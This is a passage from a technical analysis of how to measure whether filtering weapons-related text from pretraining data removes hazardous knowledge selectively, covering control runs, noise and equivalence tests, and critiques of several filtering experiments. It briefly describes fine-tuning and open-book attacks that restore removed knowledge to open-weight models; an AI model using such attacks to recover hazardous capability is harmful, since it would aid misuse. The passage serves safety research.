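If ℓ_U is 2.50, ℓ_F is 2.60 and β is 0.05, the share is (2.50/2.60)^20, or about 0.46. A 4% rise in loss therefore corresponds to losing more than half of the training computation.

The share is very sensitive to β and would be 0.68 if β were 0.1. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.050 for computation, taken from an early scaling study, but the right value depends on the test set and the models. Small errors in loss also become larger errors in the share. If ℓ_F could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.49.

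Rathi and Radford plot the unfiltered models' loss against computation on logarithmic axes, join neighbouring points with straight lines and read off the computation that matches the filtered model's loss. This method doesn't assume a single β. Suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of computation have losses of 3.00, 2.75 and 2.50, and a filtered model trained with 16 units has a loss of 2.80. The line between the first two points reaches 2.80 at about 3 units, so the filtered model is equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with 19% of the computation. If its loss were above 3.00, the developer would need an unfiltered model trained with less than 1 unit, because extending the line beyond the measured points is guesswork.

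Equivalent shares combine by multiplication, whereas score differences add. Suppose the random-removal, matched-removal and filtered runs have shares of 0.98, 0.70 and 0.20. Dividing each share by the previous one, starting from 1, gives steps of 0.98, 0.71 and 0.29, whose product is 0.20.

### Difference-in-differences

To measure how selective the filter was, the developer can subtract its effect on the adjacent test from its effect on the target test. Economists call this kind of calculation a difference-in-differences:

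D = (T_c − T_F) − (A_c − A_F)

T and A are the target and adjacent scores, F is the filtered run and c is whichever control the developer compares it with. The invented example gives these values:

| Control | Fall on target test | Fall on adjacent test | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Random-removal | 10.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Matched-removal | 8 | −2 | 10 |

Compared with the unfiltered run, the filter lowered the target test score by 8 points more than the ordinary biology score. D is largest against the matched-removal run because that comparison also includes the harmless biology that the filter kept, so that larger value shouldn't replace the targeted loss of 8 points.

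D is meaningful only if general damage to a model would lower scores on both tests by the same amount. That is unlikely when the tests differ in difficulty or when the unfiltered model's scores on them are different distances above chance. The matched-removal run scored 3 points lower than the unfiltered run on the target test and 5 points lower on the adjacent test, so D is −2 and knowledge of ordinary biology seems to have suffered more. As shares of the unfiltered run's score above chance, though, the losses are 16% and 14%, so knowledge of the target topic seems to have suffered slightly more. When the sign depends on the scale, the developer can conclude only that the removal was not clearly selective. The filtered run passes this check easily, losing 58% of the above-chance score on the target test and 9% on the adjacent one.

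The grammar study by Dai and colleagues has a similar problem. It compared drops in accuracy on different patterns in percentage points, although the reference models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 96% across patterns.

Equivalent computation is the better scale for D if the developer can train the extra unfiltered models, because it uses each test's own curve to convert scores to a shared unit. Those models also show how much the target score usually drops when general weakness lowers the adjacent score by 3 points.

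### Noise from the questions

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. For a score of p on n questions, the standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 41% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

Differences between models are more precise than this suggests, because every model answers the same questions and the ones that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If b is the number of questions that only the control gets right and c the number that only the filtered model gets right, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

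√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the matched-removal model gets 410 of 1,000 questions right and the filtered model gets 330. Only the matched-removal model is right on 160 questions (b), and only the filtered model is right on 80 (c). The standard error of the 8-point difference is 1.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.2 points.

### Noise from the training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data, with different starting parameters or a different data order, gives two different models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs, but different runs often gave different answers to the same question. On two science tests, agreement between runs was about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where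 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that would mean two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of questions. Two of the fifty runs, both of the largest size, were clear outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in their training loss. A spike like this in a filtered run would make it look as if the filter had caused general damage, so the developer should inspect the loss curves before interpreting the scores.

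Adding benchmark questions doesn't reduce the variation in scores caused by the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and scores on a 1,000-question benchmark varied about twice as much as question sampling would predict. Scores may vary less between pretraining runs than between fine-tuning runs, but a developer can't assume so.

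*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of models for ancient languages, separately estimates the noise from the choice of test questions and the noise from training. For the questions, it uses a bootstrap, redrawing the test items at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and recalculating the score each time. For training, it retrains the model with three seeds. The best model's lead of 0.13 on one task was large compared with both kinds of noise. On a second task, its lead over another model was clearly larger than the variation between seeds on only one of three measures.

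Narrow tests, including hazard tests, are usually noisier than averages over many tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether an early stage of training on artificial data helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the gain on a broad average was between 1.7 and 1.9 points. On a grammar benchmark it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either that the early stage helped or that it didn't.

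### Pairing the runs

Some of the noise disappears if the runs share their starting parameters and data order, because luck that affects both runs cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. The variance of a difference between scores X and Y is

σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

where ρ is the correlation between the paired runs. Pairing helps only as far as ρ is above zero. In the pre-pretraining study, the baseline's average moved by 0.5 points between seeds while the gain within each seed moved by only 0.2.

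The results are less encouraging in the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, who paired their runs in this way over five starting points. The paired differences varied less than independent runs with the same spread of scores would have given for only about half of the 15 patterns. For the pattern in which "only" allows "ever", pairing cut the standard deviation of the difference from an expected 8.1 points to 4.6. For "not" with "ever", the standard deviation was 6.8 points, higher than the 5.8 expected from independent runs. Five runs give rough estimates, but pairing evidently isn't a substitute for repeats. Developers should still pair their runs, since doing so takes only some care with the code.

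Pairing also allows a simple test. If two kinds of removal have the same effect, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Dai and colleagues averaged their five differences under all 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs, and the real average was the largest. If the effects were the same, the probability of this would be 1/32, or about 3%. With four pairs, the smallest possible probability is 1/16, or about 6%, so no result could pass the usual 5% threshold.

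### Which losses survive the error bars

Suppose the developer in the invented example trains five sets of four models, with the same starting parameters and data order within each set. The target test has 1,000 questions. Each of the three differences has a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the sets, so the standard error of its average is 1.8/√5, or about 0.8 points. The table also includes invented standard errors for the choice of questions, and combines the two standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

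| Loss on target test | Estimate | Error from questions | Error from training | Combined error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (U − R) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −1.9 to 2.9 |
| Topic-wide (R − M) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 to 5.2 |
| Targeted (M − F) | 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.9 to 11.1 |

Only the targeted loss has an interval that excludes zero. The topic-wide loss is probably real, but its interval just includes zero, and the interval for the volume loss runs from a small gain to a loss of almost 3 points. The intervals use two standard errors, which makes them slightly too narrow for five sets.

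The three estimates also depend on one another. If the matched-removal models happened to score a point too low, the topic-wide loss would be a point too high and the targeted loss a point too low. A developer who wants only the total loss can use U − F, which errors in the controls don't affect.

With one model per run, the combined error on the targeted loss would be about 2.3 points and the interval about 3.3 to 12.7. The interval would still exclude zero, but the developer couldn't know that, because estimating the variation between sets requires more than one set.

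### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean no drop

Developers also want to show that a filter did not harm general abilities. They usually report that any drop in scores was not statistically significant, as Chen and colleagues do for all their tests of harmless abilities at their chosen setting. A drop is not significant when its confidence interval includes zero, and the interval of a noisy test nearly always does. Small tests are noisy, so they can make a filter look harmless even when it did damage.

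An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The developer chooses a margin Δ, the largest change that would not matter, and then tries to rule out changes bigger than that. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. If d is the measured drop and SE its standard error, the developer concludes that the runs are equivalent only if

(Δ − d)/SE > 1.64 and (Δ + d)/SE > 1.64

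The first condition rules out a drop as large as the margin, and the second rules out a gain that large. A developer who worries only about harm can use the first alone. The value 1.64 gives a 5% error rate for large samples, but with five paired runs it should be 2.13.

In the invented example, the unfiltered model scored 50% on the general test and the filtered model scored 49.6%. The drop of 0.4 points is smaller than the margin of 1.5 points.

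| Standard error | d/SE | Ordinary test | (Δ − d)/SE | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | Significant drop | 11 | Equivalent |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | No significant drop | 2.2 | Equivalent |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | No significant drop | 0.9 | Inconclusive |

The ordinary test gives the same result for the middle and bottom rows, but of the two, only the middle row is evidence that the filter did little harm. The drop in the top row is real but too small to matter. Getting a standard error of 0.5 points takes about 10,000 questions if exactly one of the two models is correct on a quarter of them, not counting noise from training.

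The margin should come from a judgement about users, made before anyone sees the results. Converting it into training computation helps check whether it is really small. For a model with a loss of 2.50 and β of 0.05, a margin of 0.02 nats is equivalent to losing 15% of the training computation. Maiwald and colleagues used this margin for their protein models, where the conversion would differ. Because they trained each model once, their test accounts for variation from the choice of proteins but not for variation between training runs.

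### How a comparison can fail

An unfiltered model may know too little about the target subject, as happened with Rathi and Radford's first corpus. It will then score only a little above chance, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a filter could have lowered the score by at most 8.7 points before it reached chance. On four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used to measure accuracy, models of every size scored about the same as random guessing, so a filtering experiment on those tests would have found no harm from any filter. For this reason, Rathi and Radford dropped multiple-choice questions for their smaller models and relied on loss.

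The protein study shows a milder form of the problem. At the two largest sizes, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did the most damage on the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best. They measured the unfiltered model's loss on half of each family's sequences and the damage on the other half. If they had used the same sequences for both, a family on which the unfiltered model happened to do well would automatically have seemed more damaged.

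**Scores already at chance.** When two runs both score near 25% on a multiple-choice test, comparing them takes a different kind of test. Rathi and Radford's filtered models all scored around chance on two medical exams, but when a language model graded their answers to open-ended health questions, the models trained with token filtering did much worse than those trained with document filtering. Open-ended questions and loss on target text can therefore show differences between models that score the same on multiple choice.

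A score near chance may also mean that the model can't handle the question format. Rathi and Radford's models got 23% on held-out questions from their training mix before training on multiple-choice questions, and 66% afterwards. Every run needs the same multiple-choice training. The developer can also avoid answer letters by computing the model's loss on the text of each option after the question and choosing the option with the lowest loss.

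**Guessing from the options.** If a model can guess answers from the options alone, a hazard test understates how much knowledge the filter removed. The developer can detect this by deleting the questions and giving the model only the answer options. Suppose the unfiltered model in the invented example still gets 32% right. Raising the floor from 25% to 32% lowers the filtered run's relative score from 0.42 to 0.08, so the filter removed 92% of the knowledge that the test measures instead of 58%.

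Benchmark noise is too large when two unfiltered runs with different seeds differ by more than the controls do. Noise can also make results rise and fall as the filter gets stricter. Chen and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where filtering hurt at some thresholds and helped at others. The developer needs more test questions if most of the noise comes from the test, and more training runs if it comes from training.

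A developer who tries several matched sets and chooses which one to report after seeing the results can find a targeted loss where none exists. If ten sets differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will be about 2.3 points above the average, and that whole gap will count as targeted loss. Warning signs include a margin just larger than the measured drop, or a result for only one of several filter thresholds with no reason given for the choice. Readers can rarely detect such choices from a finished paper, so the developer should publish a dated plan that states the margin, the matching rules and the main test before training starts. If the threshold must depend on the results, the developer can choose it using half of the target questions and report the score on the other half.

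## Two experiments on weapons-related knowledge and what their controls allow

In two published experiments, researchers filtered weapons-related text out of a corpus and trained language models from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford filtered text related to biological weapons. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both teams compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, but neither ran a random-removal or matched-removal control.

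AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post about protein models, cites both experiments as a sign that filtering can weaken a model in one domain while leaving others largely intact. The scores support this for distant subjects such as law or history. It is less clear from the scores whether the filters separated hazardous biology from ordinary biology, but some of the published comparisons help answer that.

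### Training the *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model in two stages. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents. The final stage used another 50 billion tokens, half of them new web text and the rest mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions. The team included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would score well on the hazard test, which would leave room for a filter to lower the score. One run took about five days on 128 GPUs.

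The strong filter used only the blocklist of 6,178 terms. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 35 million documents in the main stage. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "interferon response" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that students use to copy DNA. Notes for an ordinary laboratory course could easily contain two such terms.

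Another model in the same project, trained with an "extra-weak" filter, helps estimate how much harmless text the strong filter removed. In the filter's second stage, a classifier gives each flagged document a probability of being hazardous. The team normally removed documents with a probability above 0.0105 (about 1%), but raised the cut-off to 0.5 for the extra-weak filter. That filter removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents, while the strong filter, which uses the blocklist alone, removed 8.42%. By the classifier's estimate, then, about nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were more likely to be harmless than hazardous.

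The classifier may underestimate the danger of some documents, because its hazardous training examples came mostly from research papers and rewritten versions of them. Even so, the strong filter was probably closer to a broad cut of biology and medicine text than to a precise removal of dangerous text. That makes the matched-removal run the most important missing comparison.

### Scores on the target and general tests

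The team measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The first contains the 868 multiple-choice questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the team scored each answer separately by its length-corrected probability, without showing the model the options together.

This table gives the results, in percent, for the unfiltered model and four filtered ones. "Both" means that the classifier could clear documents the blocklist had flagged.

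| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |
| Blocklist | Both | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Both | Both | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 |

The model trained with the strong filter (second row) lost 42% of its margin above chance on the multiple-choice questions and did no better than guessing on the cloze test. Its scores fell by 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 on cloze. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 2.3 and 2.0 points, so the falls are far too large to come from the choice of questions. On MMLU, the model lost only 9% of its margin above chance.

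Having less training data can't explain much of the fall in the hazard score. If every fact behind the unfiltered model's 18-point margin on the multiple-choice questions appeared in only one document, randomly removing 8.42% of documents would reduce that margin by about 8.42%, or 1.5 points. Most facts appear more than once, so the real loss would be smaller. Even if the removed share of tokens were twice the share of documents, the loss would be at most about 3 points.

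A random-removal run would have been more useful for the general tests. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so the 1.7-point drop is about three standard errors. The four subjects closest to the filter's target (virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology) make up only about one in twenty of those questions, so accuracy on them would have had to fall by around 33 points to account for the whole drop. Some of the loss must therefore have been in other subjects, perhaps medicine and nutrition, or have come from a slight weakening of the model overall. Without a random-removal run, or at least a second unfiltered run, nobody can tell whether the model lost anything general.

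Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, vary much more, from 47.08% to 54.05% across the five models. The test has about 5,000 passages, so its sampling error is under 1 point, and filtering out biology text would not obviously improve reading comprehension by 7 points. The two models whose final-stage filter included the classifier scored highest. The final data mix may affect LAMBADA scores, or the pattern may be chance, since the team trained only one model of each kind.

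The team's headline figure for general ability averages LAMBADA with three other tests. This average rose from 56.05% for the unfiltered model to 57.88% for the model in the third row, and LAMBADA accounts for 1.74 of those 1.83 points. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered ones between 58.3% and 59.2%. Filtering probably did little harm to general ability, but the results don't show that it helped.

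### Comparing wider and narrower filters

The table includes a partial substitute for the missing matched-removal run. The blocklist alone removes more text than the blocklist plus the classifier, because the classifier returns harmless-looking documents, mostly on biology and medicine, to the corpus. If losing such text had caused much of the fall in the hazard score, returning it should have raised the score.

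Putting the additional text that the wider filter removed back into the main stage made little difference. When the final stage used only the blocklist, the multiple-choice score rose by 1.4 points and the cloze score by 0.8. When it used both filters, the multiple-choice score rose by 1.3 points and the cloze score fell by 1.0. These differences are within the noise from the questions. The wider filter therefore removed a lot of additional text without lowering the hazard score much further, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the loss of knowledge was targeted.

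The evidence has gaps. With a cut-off of about 1%, the classifier cleared only documents it rated almost certainly harmless, so the narrower filter still removed a lot of borderline biology. The models that got the harmless text back were still missing the hazardous text. Ordinary virology might help a model understand a hazardous paper but be of little use without it. If so, restoring the virology would leave the score low, even though removing only the virology would also have lowered it. The cloze scores are uninformative here because all four filtered models were already near chance.

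The extra-weak filter would be a stronger test because it removed only about a ninth as many main-stage documents as the blocklist did. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model with this filter but left it out of their table of filtering results. If it scores about 35% on the multiple-choice questions, most of the loss came from a small set of documents that the classifier was fairly sure were hazardous. If it scores close to the unfiltered model's 43%, either the classifier missed much of the hazardous text or removing harmless biology caused much of the loss. The weights are public, so anyone with a few GPUs could run this test.

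The same data would also make it easy to build a matched-removal run for the extra-weak filter. In the main stage, that filter removed about 3.9 million documents, and the blocklist flagged another 31 million that the classifier scored below 0.5. A developer could remove 3.9 million of those 31 million, matched to the filtered documents for length and source, and leave the hazardous documents in. The strong filter is harder to match because it removes everything the blocklist flags, so the control would need biology text without the hazard vocabulary.

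None of the 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues released is a random-removal or matched-removal run. Most are filtered or unfiltered models, and the others add synthetic text or safeguards applied after pretraining. They write that keeping every setting the same except the data "allows us to make causal claims" about filtering. This is true of the filter as a whole, but the filter also removed millions of harmless documents.

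### Signs that ordinary biology affects the hazard score

Two other results in the same project suggest that part of the hazard score depends on general familiarity with biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further by teaching them false information. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite 24,453 hazard-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other was radically changed and full of references to high-school cell biology. Adding either version to the final stage of training often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of the fall after filtering came from losing that familiarity, and a matched-removal run would have shown a similar fall. The subtly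 altered papers may also have kept some true facts, so the result is suggestive at most.

On the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 73.33% right. The strongly filtered model got 49.14%, and the model with the blocklist in the main stage and both filters in the final stage got 56.79%. In a separate analysis of the 868 harder questions, the same three models got 43.20%, 34.68% and 33.87%.

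| Questions | Margin lost, blocklist throughout | Margin lost, both filters in final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable from the options | 50% | 34% |
| Not guessable | 47% | 51% |

The strong filter cut the margin above chance by about half on both kinds of question. A filter that removed only hazardous facts should have left the guessable questions relatively unharmed. When the final stage kept the harmless biology, the model recovered much of its score on the guessable questions and none on the other questions. This is the expected pattern if the guessable questions mostly measure familiarity with the subject and the others mostly measure specific knowledge. However, the 7.7-point recovery, measured on 405 questions, is only about twice its standard error. A model may also answer a "guessable" question by recognising one option as a true statement, which takes knowledge.

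With the strong filter, the score on the full set fell from 52.79% to 39.91%. The guessable questions are about a third of the set but produced more than half of that drop, so the fall probably includes a substantial topic-wide loss. The harder subset is the better measure of targeted loss.

### Fine-tuning attacks and open-book questions

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether filtered models resist tampering. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a few hundred steps are enough to undo most safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers. The filtered models learned some of the material but stayed well below the unfiltered model in hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid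 circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

These results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not just failing to express it. They don't show whether the models lost only the targeted knowledge or knowledge across the whole topic. A model that had lost a lot of ordinary virology would also learn slowly from specialist virology papers, because it would lack the background to understand them. Running the same attack on a matched-removal model would show how much of the resistance comes from removing the hazardous documents. If that model resisted almost as well, the blocklist's breadth would improve safety but make the filtered models less useful to legitimate users.

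The open-book test is evidence that filtering did not weaken the models in general. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, so they could still read technical biology and pick out an answer. A general loss of reading ability is therefore unlikely to explain their low scores without the abstract. Their ability to use an abstract they are given is a safety weakness, since an attacker can supply the missing text.

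### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They built the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized and don't report what share of the text the filter removed.

Because of this refill, the expected volume loss is close to zero, and a random-removal run would add little. However, the team matched the number of examples, not tokens, so if the filter tended to remove long documents, the filtered model trained on somewhat less text.

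The score on the hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the team reports as a 33% relative reduction. The team doesn't explain the error of ±0.4 points on each score. It must measure something other than the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because even the full set of 3,668 WMDP questions would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for one model. It may be the variation between repeated runs, which would be more useful.

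Because the volume loss should be near zero, the 2.9-point fall is the sum of topic-wide and targeted loss, plus noise. A matched-removal run would have separated the two losses. If removing the same amount of harmless chemistry and biology data lowered the score to 32.2%, for example, about half of the reported effect would be topic-wide, and the targeted reduction would be nearer 16% than 33%. If the errors of ±0.4 are standard errors, the difference between the matched-removal and filtered runs would have an error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a split like this.

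To check that the filter spared ordinary science, the team used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and scores did not drop significantly at the threshold they chose. MMLU has about 760 such questions at high-school and college level. If exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, and a drop of 2.9 points would not be significant. The MMLU test could therefore have missed a loss as large as the one on the hazard test, unless the team averaged over enough runs to reduce the error. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the harmful information the filter was meant to remove. This is direct evidence of the filter's precision, though the team doesn't say how many samples they read or how many were harmless.

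The team selected one threshold out of several, and a result picked this way tends to look better than it would in a fresh run. They also plotted the results at the other thresholds, which reduces the problem. At most of these, the hazard score fell while the harmless scores, except mathematics, held up.

### The classifier that should have worked better

Models whose training data was filtered by a small classifier, with a much larger model double-checking its choices, scored slightly higher on the hazard test than unfiltered models. This is the most puzzling result in the experiment. Chen and colleagues blame the synthetic documents used to rank the classifiers, and also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt. If they are right about the prompt, the larger model wrongly cleared hazardous documents, which kept the hazard score up.

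Another possible explanation is that the first classifier lowered the hazard score largely by removing ordinary chemistry and biology. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, the two-step filter removed a subset of what the first classifier removed on its own. Removing that subset did not lower the score, so the drop depended on documents that the larger model considered harmless. This explanation holds if the larger model was right about most of those documents.

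A false-positives-only run would distinguish the two explanations, though it needs labels that don't come from either classifier. Specialists could read a few hundred of the documents that the larger model cleared. If most were hazardous, the team's explanation would be right. If most were harmless, the developer could train a model with only those documents removed and see whether the hazard score fell by the same 2.9 points.

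The slight rise may be chance variation between training runs. A second unfiltered model would show how much scores vary without filtering. The rise could also be real, because replacing the removed documents with fresh ones from the pool may have improved the training mix. A random-removal run through the same pipeline would have controlled for both possibilities.

### Wei and O'Brien on whether filtering is worth doing

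In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had looked into filtering pretraining data about chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. He said the main argument for filtering is that if a model knew little about dangerous topics, developers wouldn't have to worry about users tricking it into answering or thieves copying its weights. But models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they learned in training matters less. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data and found that it didn't give enough assurance.

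Wei's point about tools doesn't depend on any control run. A filter could remove only the knowledge it targets and still fail to prevent misuse if the model can look that knowledge up. The open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* support this, since the filtered models could use hazardous text when it was provided to them. The argument is strongest for closed models, whose developers can monitor what users ask. Developers can't do this once the weights are downloadable, so the model's ignorance may be one of the few protections left.

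Another objection is that filtering is too crude. Anthropic later called it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, whoever is using it. A false-positives-only run would show whether a better classifier could preserve more knowledge for legitimate users. If that run keeps most of the adjacent knowledge that the filtered run loses, the harmless and hazardous knowledge come from the same documents, and a filter can't remove the hazardous knowledge without also removing the harmless knowledge.

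Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work for *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account left out the details needed to judge the negative result. He asked how much the dangerous ability fell compared with neighbouring knowledge, whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages, and whether Anthropic had tried to repair lost knowledge with more safe data. He also asked what kind of tests Anthropic used and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

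O'Brien called the choice of what replaces the removed text subtle but important. In his team's work, replacing flagged documents with more general biology text recovered most of the lost harmless knowledge. A report that leaves out the replacement strategy is hard to interpret, because two teams could use the same classifier and find very different losses if one filled the gap with web pages and the other with biology papers.

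The published scores partly support him. When the team used only the blocklist in both stages, the model lost 1.71 points on MMLU. When the final stage instead kept the cleared documents and added more of them to replace the removed ones, the model lost only 0.10. This changed two things at once, so the recovery could come from the extra biology or from the less aggressive filter. When the main stage also used the narrower filter, the same change in the final stage recovered 0.75 of the 1.76 points lost, less than half. The scores cover all MMLU subjects and come from single runs, so they only roughly test a claim about biology.

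A proper test of whether a filter removes only the knowledge it targets would train three models with the same text removed. In place of the removed documents, the first would get repeats of the remaining text, the second general web text, and the third harmless biology text. The differences between their scores on adjacent knowledge would be the effect of the replacement text. A developer should also check the third model's score on the targeted knowledge, because the added biology may restore some of the hazardous knowledge or the model's ability to guess the answers.

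O'Brien agreed that it will be hard to make simple filters precise. He suggested training a filtered model for most users, then continuing to train a copy on the removed data for registered specialists such as biologists. That plan limits the harm from losing a whole topic but requires a second model. Later in 2026 he worried that his own work had made filtering look too promising for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing data or supply it in the prompt. He thinks the harder problem is making models resist learning or using the knowledge at all.

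### What developers have published

O'Brien and colleagues complain about a lack of detail on filtering, and documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have this problem. AISI notes that developers have sometimes justified releasing a model's weights by pointing to strict filtering. The quality of the evidence therefore affects irreversible decisions, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

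The most specific report from a developer in 2026 came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that the company had reduced the cyber-offensive ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from its training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still scored higher than the company's previous model.

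The experiment compares an unfiltered run with a filtered one, which is more than most developers publish. The filtered run scored 9.5 points lower, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered score was close to the maximum, so a harder test might show a larger difference. O'Brien thought the results were weak for a measure that drew headlines about curbing the model's hacking ability.

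The experiment may provide little evidence about pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more computation spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in this later training. If so, the filter could have affected only what the model learned after pretraining, and any security knowledge K3 had already learned from its corpus would have remained. To test pretraining filtering, Moonshot AI would have needed to filter K3's original corpus.

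The company wanted to keep ordinary programming ability, and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. This comparison can't show whether the filter reduced that ability, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training than K3. The relevant comparison is between the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro on coding tasks unrelated to security.

A matched-removal run for this kind of filter would keep the security material and remove the same amount of ordinary programming data and the same number of ordinary coding environments. Finding and exploiting a vulnerability takes general skill in reading code and using tools, so losing practice at ordinary programming might also lower the exploit score. If the score fell to, say, 85%, more than half of the measured effect would come from less practice with code in general. Moonshot AI promised to release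 the model's weights by 4 November 2026, but outsiders would also need the training data and an enormous amount of computation to run this comparison, so in practice only the developer can supply the control.

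## Evidence that can stand in for a missing control

Outsiders usually can't train the missing control runs, so they have to judge a filter from the runs its developers published. Several studies trained more than one filtered model, varying the width of the filter, the quality of its labels or the size of the model. Comparing these models can often rule out volume loss, the effect a random-removal run would have measured. Separating targeted loss from topic-wide loss this way is much harder, because almost none of the models were trained with the target text left in and harmless text on the subject removed.

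### Filters of different widths in a protein model

Two filters are nested if the wider one removes everything the narrower one does, and more. If the harm comes from the loss of training data volume, it should grow with the amount removed.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a database of about 49.5 million protein sequences. The models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, so their loss is measured in nats, like a language model's. The study used four nested filters.

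| What the filter removes | Entries removed | Share of database |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

Every model trained for 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens. The researchers truncated each sequence to 1,024 tokens, so the database holds at most 51 billion tokens and every model went through it at least six times. The model trained with the widest filter saw each remaining sequence about 5% more often.

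At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the widest raised it by 0.161. At every size, the loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's.

Having less training data can't explain these results. A model short of data should do worse on every kind of protein, but the viral loss rose at least 12 times as much as the non-viral loss. For small removals, a scaling law also predicts that loss rises roughly in proportion to the share of data removed. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect was only 1.6 times as large. If reduced volume had caused the narrowest filter's 0.102-nat rise, the widest filter would have added more than 4 nats, about twice the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins.

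The researchers also saved the 650-million-parameter models every 25,000 steps and tested them on a larger set of sequences. Between the first and last snapshots, the widest filter's effect on viral loss grew from 0.058 to 0.147 nats, while its effect on non-viral loss shrank from 0.005 to 0.002. Extra repetition of the training data would probably have made both effects grow.

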